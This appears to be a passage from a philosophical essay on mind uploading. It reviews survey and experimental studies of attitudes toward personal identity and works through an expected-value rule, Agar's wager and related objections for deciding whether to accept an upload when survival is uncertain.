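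The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that such studies confuse similarity with numerical identity. We say that a man is "not the same person" since his divorce, but we still expect him to pay his old debts. This is a strong objection to reading the ratings as a popular theory of survival. It is weaker against reading them as a measure of which changes people mind most, since a woman may dread becoming cruel even though she knows that the cruel person will still be her.

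### Whether an upload is right or wrong

Most research on public attitudes to uploading has been about morality. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 952 participants. In the pilot, 268 Americans read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body then falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer.

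People who cared about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned the scientist more. Readers of science fiction approved more, as did people who were anxious about death or who condemned suicide. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people see uploading as a kind of suicide. But the story ends with the scientist waking up, so anyone who accepts the story as told has already accepted that he survives.

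Laakasuo and colleagues varied the details in later studies, and their main findings did not depend on whether the mind went into a computer, a chimpanzee or an android, or on whether the scientist's body died. So the moral reactions apparently do not come from the philosophers' worry about a surviving original. The overall level of approval varies. People in the Finnish part of the research generally disapproved whatever the target was, according to a summary, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018).

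In a larger study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers, who rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way" from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among those who thought that the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among those who believed that it lives on. People who felt that their own lives mattered more in the scheme of things also approved slightly less (correlation −0.19).

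These differences are real but modest, since all three averages lie within about half a point of 4, the middle of the scale. Uploading may appeal more to people who expect nothing else after death, or believers may think the machine would leave the soul behind, or both. The results cannot separate these explanations because participants were not asked whether the scientist had survived or whether they would do the same, and people can approve of a choice they would not make themselves.

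### Monks who deny a lasting self

Like many Buddhist philosophers, Parfit thought that people who stopped believing in a lasting self should fear death less and care more about others. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do. They compared Tibetan monks and nuns living in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus in India and Americans, and expected the monks and nuns to be the least afraid of death and the most generous.

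To check what each group believed, the researchers first asked 520 people to rate from 0 to 100 how connected they expected to be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, in personality, beliefs, values and goals. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether "some essential core" of the self stays exactly the same throughout life. Another questionnaire listed ten thoughts that might make death less frightening, including that no self lasts over time.

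In the measure of fear, 1,585 people rated reasons why dying a year from now might frighten them. Four of the reasons concerned the destruction of the self or the personality. Finally, 1,181 people imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could take the dose or let it go to a stranger with the same disease, who would gain anywhere from a month to more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many would have kept the dose no matter how much time the stranger would gain.

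| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in an unchanging core (1–7) | Find reassurance in having no lasting self | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
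| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, yet they feared its destruction most and gave away the least. They were not just repeating doctrine, since thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist ought to answer the questions about fear, gave an average of 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death was about the same as that of most other groups. Only their fear of losing the self, which the doctrine is supposed to relieve, was unusually high.

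Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics were more honest about the medicine, or thought that their own lives would do more good than a stranger's, but neither would explain their fear of death. A weaker belief in an afterlife might explain it, but the monastics believed in one as much as the other religious groups did. Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics had not absorbed the doctrine deeply enough. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to them that they were there, whatever they believe about selves. Even the Tibetan saint Milarepa, in his autobiography, describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones in their ruined home, and he writes as the same person who found them.

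Buddhist philosophers have a similar explanation. They distinguish a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an inborn clinging to the self, which only long meditation can loosen. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study did not test whether it does. The groups in the study also differ in many ways besides this belief. For example, people who are troubled by death may be more likely to enter a monastery, in which case the doctrine did not cause their fear.

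The results are a reason to be cautious when people say that Parfit's view comforts them. Parfit and Hughes both welcomed the thought that there is no lasting self, but 95 per cent of the monastics also said that it reassured them, and they were the group most afraid of death. Karnofsky's suggestion that sceptics try believing in constant replacement for a week also looks less promising, since the monastics had been training for much longer.

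But the study only partly tests Parfit's prediction, which was mainly about the fear of distant death, because its participants imagined dying within a year. Nichols and colleagues also cite evidence that beliefs about the self can affect less frightening decisions. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky found in 2011 that people who expect to change more are less patient about rewards, and later work linked such beliefs to charitable giving. Someone who accepted Parfit's view might save less for old age or give more to charity, and still be terrified by a terminal diagnosis.

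### Which claims the answers can test

None of these results shows whether a person would survive a given procedure. If animalists are right, scan-and-copy uploading kills even a practitioner who is sure that it would revive him. A philosopher who calls uploading death may be refusing something nearly as good as ordinary life, if Parfit is right. Surveys may at least show how people use the words "same person", although on Parfit's view nothing important depends on how they use them.

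The monastics' responses count against the prediction that concern *will* weaken once people accept Parfit's argument. They don't refute his claim that concern *should* weaken, because people can have feelings they have no good reason to have. The responses also show that ratings of connectedness are a poor measure of concern. If the monastics had valued their future in proportion to their average rating of 6 out of 100, six more months would have been worth about eleven days to them, yet most of them would not give up the dose that provided those months to give a stranger five years.

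The answers about an unchanging core bear on Weir's complaint that transhumanists promise one thing and supply another. Americans agreed fairly strongly that they have such a core, and non-religious people believed in it as much as Christians did. Many likely customers for uploading may therefore want more than psychological continuity, although some respondents may have been thinking of their character, which an accurate upload would keep. McKenzie and colleagues say the vast majority of people who pursue biostasis want their personal experience to continue, but give no figures.

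Weir's prediction that few people would upload for the sake of the continuities alone remains untested. The philosophers who answered "death" did not have to say whether they would want the upload anyway, nor did the participants who judged the scientist have to say what they would give up to follow him. A direct test would be to tell people that the upload will be somebody else, then ask how much they would give up for an upload with all their memories and plans, and how much for an equally happy one with none of them. If they offered about the same for both, Weir would be right.

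## How to choose when survival is uncertain

The PhilPapers survey found philosophers divided about whether a person would survive uploading, and anyone who waits for them to agree may die first. A customer who has read both sides may still be unsure, but she can work out how confident of surviving she needs to be before she accepts. This depends heavily on what she would get by declining.

### A rule for accepting or declining

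Let p be her credence that the procedure preserves her, meaning her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. V is the value of the life it leads to, and B is the value to her of the life she will have if she declines. Finally, f is the share of V that still counts for her if the resulting being turns out to be somebody else. For someone who cares only about survival, f is zero. For a follower of Parfit considering an accurate copy, it is close to one. She does better to accept if:

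pV + (1 − p)fV > B

In this illustration, an upload would live for 10,000 good years, and the customer puts her chance of surviving at 10 per cent. If f is zero, accepting is worth 1,000 good years to her. If f is 0.2, the years the upload would live without her add 0.9 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 1,800, for a total of 2,800. The table compares these figures with three values for declining, the largest of which is Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years for a rejuvenated biological life.

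| Who is choosing | Value of declining (years) | Choice if f = 0 | Choice if f = 0.2 | Lowest p that justifies accepting if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a month to live | 0.08 | Accept | Accept | About 1 in 120,000 |
| Someone with 40 years left | 40 | Accept | Accept | 0.4% |
| Someone with a rejuvenated life ahead | 1,400 | Decline | Accept | 14% |

For the dying patient, almost any chance is worth taking. For the person with a rejuvenated life ahead, the choice depends on f, and it changes when f is only about 4 per cent. She can accept without sharing Parfit's view, as long as she cares a little about her memories and plans continuing in somebody else.

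A superintelligence that could copy a mind could probably also rejuvenate a body, which would make refusing to upload more valuable. In the table, the option of rejuvenation raises the confidence a customer needs in surviving the upload from 0.4 per cent to 14 per cent. People often defend uploading by comparing it with death, which is fair for anyone now alive but leaves out this option.

The rule also gives the ten-thousandth year of life the same weight as the tenth. If a person's concern for her future halves every fifty years, the 1,400-year life is worth about 69 fully connected years to her today and the 10,000-year life about 72. The longer life then adds so little that, with f at zero, she should decline unless she is at least 96 per cent sure of surviving. Even an f of 0.2 no longer comes close to changing her answer.

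### Agar's wager

Agar's book *Humanity's End* (2010) contains the best-known argument for declining to upload, which he models on Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In Agar's version, we bet on either Ray Kurzweil, who thinks computers will be able to think, or the philosopher John Searle, who thinks they never will. Searle imagines sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers satisfy native speakers, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He believes computers handle symbols the same way, so an upload would have no conscious thoughts.

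Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that someone who declines to upload her mind goes on living whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, and can still have any enhancements that leave her brain intact. If she uploads and Kurzweil is right, she gains a longer life, freedom from disease and a far greater intellect. If Searle is right, she dies and a machine without experiences takes her place. Agar thinks a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right, or even a lower one, makes uploading irrational.

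The rule does not support this with the numbers used so far. At 80 per cent confidence and with f at zero, uploading is worth 8,000 years, far more than 1,400. Declining is justified only if the life she keeps is worth more than 80 per cent of the life she could gain. The wager therefore depends less on the risk of death than on Agar's claim that moderate enhancement would be nearly as good for her as a successful upload.

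Agar supports that claim with a comparison to lotteries. Few of us would swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the expected payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, living long, staying healthy, playing better bridge and learning foreign languages easily would satisfy most of people's desires, and few people want anything that only an upload's intellect could provide. An upload might also stop caring about her children. He suspects that most parents find this as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect their children.

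Fading concern is another reason to agree with Agar. An 80 per cent chance of 72 fully connected years is worth about 57 such years, which is less than 69. So his conclusion holds for a person whose concern halves every fifty years, but not for one who cares equally about every good year ahead.

Agar makes an exception for people who are dying, since they have little to lose. He expects few of them by the time uploading arrives, because medicine may already have reached what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, when new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining lives each year. A LessWrong post with the same title as Agar's essay, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, quotes the objection that this is "a curiously techno-optimistic view". The view is more plausible if a superintelligence does the research, because copying a mind seems at least as hard as keeping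 a body healthy. In any case, the order in which the technologies arrive matters only because it affects which options a particular person has when she chooses. Danaher similarly argues in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) that someone with no other way to stay alive may still have good reason to upload.

The wager also differs from the rule in what it means for uploading to fail. If Searle is right, nobody wakes up in the computer, so nobody carries on the customer's plans and Parfit's consolation is unavailable. It helps to divide p into two parts. Let c be the chance that the upload is conscious, and s the chance that a conscious upload is the customer. Accepting is then worth:

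c × (s + (1 − s)f) × V

Suppose that f is 0.2 and V is 10,000. A customer who is 80 per cent sure that uploads are conscious, but gives a conscious upload only a one-in-eight chance of being her, has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Accepting is worth 2,400 years to her. Another customer is only 20 per cent sure that uploads are conscious, but gives a conscious upload an even chance of being her. She also has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, but accepting is worth only 1,200 years to her, so she should decline if a rejuvenated life is available. Agar adds a reason to worry about whether uploads would be conscious. Much of the brain's unconscious processing, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, is very fast compared with conscious thought. If conscious thought has a maximum speed, an upload that ran a million times faster than a brain might have no experiences, and slowing it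 down would remove much of the benefit.

### Levy's criticism and Agar's reply

In his book, Agar wrote that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that a rule against every action that might cause death forbids too much to guide anyone, since it would rule out even crossing the road. Danaher explains for IEET that it would also forbid the brain implants that Agar accepts. If the brain does not consist of separable modules, replacing one part of it might end consciousness. Levy also thinks that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

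Agar's reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), concedes the main point. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he now argues that the risk is substantial, not merely above zero. He relies on a principle of epistemic modesty: if people who disagree with us have equally good access to the facts and no ulterior motive, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would refuse the offer.

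Danaher complains that this only restates the wager. It is also persuasive because the prize is small. Someone with forty years left should refuse to risk them for the equivalent of one extra good day unless she is more than 99.99 per cent sure of winning. Her refusal implies nothing about what she should do when the prize is thousands of years of life.

Levy also accuses Agar of changing his point of view halfway through the argument. Agar measures the benefits of uploading by our present desires, but its risks by how much our rejuvenated descendants would have to lose. In Danaher's account for IEET, most people would rather have £1 million for certain than a 1 per cent chance of £150 million, but a multi-millionaire might prefer the gamble. People who already have centuries of healthy life might feel the same way about becoming uploads. Agar replies in his 2011 essay that nobody can adopt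 the standpoint of a superintelligent being before becoming one. This is true, but a rejuvenated woman of six hundred isn't superintelligent, and she may have done most of what she wanted as a human being. Agar's argument gives her a reason to decline only while she still finds her biological life nearly as good as the alternative.

Levy is right that people accept small risks of death all the time, but the expected loss from those risks grows with the length of life. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of death reduces life expectancy by about a day and a half for someone with forty years left, and by about seven weeks for someone with 1,400 years left. Agar predicts in *Humanity's End* that fear of death would dominate very long lives. Bhattacharya and Simpson reply in *Life in Over-abundance* (2014) that this prediction relies on doubtful assumptions about how people respond to risk, and that even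 if the assumptions were true, such fears would be unlikely to dominate anyone's life.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule adds up values as though they were in the same unit under every theory of identity. Suppose a customer is 90 per cent confident in a theory on which uploading kills her, and 10 per cent confident in one on which it preserves everything she cares about. She would lose 1,400 years by accepting if the first theory is true, and gain 8,600 if the second is. Weighted by her confidence, the loss is 1,260 years and the gain is 860, so she should decline. But if a year of life were worth only half as much on the first theory, the weighted loss would fall to 630 and she should accept. Weir's argument would instead reduce the gain, because he thinks reductionists have reason to value their own future only modestly.

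Neither theory provides a way to compare the value it gives a year of life with the value the other gives it. We can assume that an ordinary year is worth the same on both, as the examples above do, but someone who cares less about her future since reading Parfit will reject that. Another approach is a "moral parliament", in which delegates for each theory have influence in proportion to her confidence in it and bargain with one another. Bostrom mentions this idea and thinks his own way of counting might be one caucus among several. The delegates might agree on precautions that require little sacrifice, even if they could not agree on what a year is worth.

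A large enough promise also outweighs any doubt about survival. If a customer gives herself a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, an offer of ten billion years is still worth 10,000 to her, so under the rule she should give up her 1,400. A superintelligence that wanted more customers would only need to promise more years. She could ignore chances below some cut-off, but any cut-off would be arbitrary. Fading concern is a less arbitrary limit, because it caps what any length of life is worth to her today. But it doesn't cap how good each year could be, so an offer to make each year a million times better would raise the same problem.

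V can also be negative. The LessWrong post *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* reports the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for ages. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that whoever controls the computer torments the upload for all 10,000 years, and that a year of torment is as bad as a hundred good years are good. The chance of a good life adds 9,900 to V and the chance of torment subtracts 10,000, so V is −100. Even the patient with a month to live should then decline, however sure she is that the upload would be her. If she is sure that it would not be her, she still has a moral reason not to create someone who might be tortured.

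The rule covers only what is good for the customer, so it leaves out the impersonal value of the upload's life and the interests of people who would miss her. Bostrom accepts that his count of life-years has a similar gap, because people also care about other things, such as whether their children have happy lives. These considerations could decide a close case. But the value of another happy mind is rarely a good reason to destroy a healthy brain, because a superintelligence that could build an upload could presumably build other happy minds without destroying anyone's brain.

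### Waiting

The rule assumes that the customer must accept now or never. If the offer stays open, a rejuvenated person can wait cheaply, because at a yearly risk of death of 0.07 per cent she has a 99.3 per cent chance of being alive in ten years. Suppose that f is zero, p is 0.1, and a decade of research will establish whether the procedure preserves her. She can then upload if it does and keep her biological life if it does not. Waiting is worth:

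10 + 0.993 × (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 1,400) ≈ 2,250 years

Uploading immediately is worth 1,000, compared with 1,400 for never uploading. An unrejuvenated patient with a 10 per cent risk of dying each year has much less to gain from the research, because she has only a 35 per cent chance of living to see the result.

The research is valuable only if it could change her decision. With f at 0.2, an upload that was certainly somebody else would still be worth 2,000 years to her, which is more than she gets by declining. So she would accept uploading whatever the research found about identity, though she might wait to learn whether uploads are conscious or whether they suffer. On the further-fact view, no experiment could show whether she would survive. An animalist already believes she would not survive scan-and-copy uploading, because it destroys the organism, but delay gives engineers time to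 find a method that leaves it alive.

Bostrom finds that the launch of superintelligence should be delayed longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Progress in understanding consciousness has been slow. Agar observes that philosophers still take seriously ancient Greek answers to questions about the mind, while scientists treat Greek physics as a historical curiosity.

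A better plan may be to postpone uploading until death is near. B is then almost zero, and the customer has already had her biological life. If all good years count equally, the plan is worth 1,400 + 1,000 = 2,400 years to her when f is zero and 4,200 when f is 0.2, which is more than uploading now in both cases. Postponing also does well on every view of identity, because she loses almost nothing if she would not survive the upload and gets both lives if she would. Postponing does less well if an uploaded year is much better than a biological one and her concern for the distant future fades.

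The plan could fail if she died suddenly, since accidents would still kill rejuvenated people. She would need a recent scan in storage, made without harming her brain, and Chalmers did not foresee a technique that could make one soon. Brain preservation after death is a cruder way to postpone the decision. Chalmers thinks reviving a preserved brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, so preservation might also suit people who reject uploading, provided nobody destroys the brain to scan it.

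### Small steps, a way back and other people's experience

If the original stays alive, animalists and brain-based materialists lose nothing when a clinic starts the copy, and Parfit's followers gain a second future. But the original needs a life worth having. In the novel *Mindscan*, as Nautilus recounts, Jake's possessions pass to his android copy, and Jake loses his legal identity and has to live out his days in a colony on the moon. Agar doubts that uploads and biological people could live together on stable terms, because the uploads' powers would grow ever faster while those of biological people barely changed. Storing a scan and not running it while the original is alive would avoid both problems.

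Small steps matter most to people who think a person survives only if her brain continues, but that its material can change. Weber calls a closely related position the narrow mental view, on which a person's later mental states must come from her earlier ones through the same lasting mental hardware. The wide mental view allows any cause. On the narrow view, a person can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. She can survive both on the wide view, so small steps only give her chances to stop. A believer in souls may feel safer with small steps but cannot check whether they make her safer.

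A brain-based materialist who replaces parts of her brain with circuits has to stop before the circuits take over, and she may not notice when they do. Agar would accept replacements for peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but he compares complete replacement with Alzheimer's disease. He imagines a patient with an electronic assistant that tells her the names she has forgotten. The patient probably knows the assistant is there. If Searle is right, someone whose neurons were replaced with chips would lose her mind in a similar way, but she would still perform every task and so have no sign that anything was wrong.

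A mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. If technicians can keep a customer's brain and body intact and restore her after ten years, she loses ten years to a failed trial instead of 1,400. An animalist or brain-based materialist would need the original tissue back, but an accurate file of her old mind would be enough for a follower of Parfit.

Such a trial would still not show whether she had survived. Agar imagines surgeons removing the parts of a patient's brain that do arithmetic, storing them safely and putting an implant in their place. The surgeons then ask her whether multiplying five by five feels any different. He doubts that she could tell, because she would be aware of reaching 25 whether neurons or the implant had calculated it. Similarly, a woman restored after ten years in a computer could not tell whether she had lived those years. If the technicians copied the upload's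 memories into her brain, she would seem to remember the years even if somebody else, or nobody, had lived them.

A person who lets others go first can learn whether the procedure loses memories, alters character or causes misery, and whether clinics are dishonest. This is most of what a follower of Parfit needs to know, because tests can measure the connections she cares about. An animalist can learn whether the procedure leaves the organism alive, and a brain-based materialist can learn whether it leaves the brain alive. But the uploads' own reports do not help anyone who is unsure which theory of identity is true, because accurate replicas would report survival whether or not the original people had died. A customer who began with a 10 per cent credence that she would survive should still have that credence after a million such reports.

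Uploads' reports about consciousness have the same weakness. Agar points out that if Searle is right, an upload could do the machine equivalent of introspection and sincerely insist that it was conscious while experiencing nothing. Chalmers expects that partial uploads would convince most people anyway, and that doubting their consciousness would come to seem like doubting that of people of another ethnicity. The customer would then probably become more confident along with everyone else, even though she had learned nothing new about whether she would survive.
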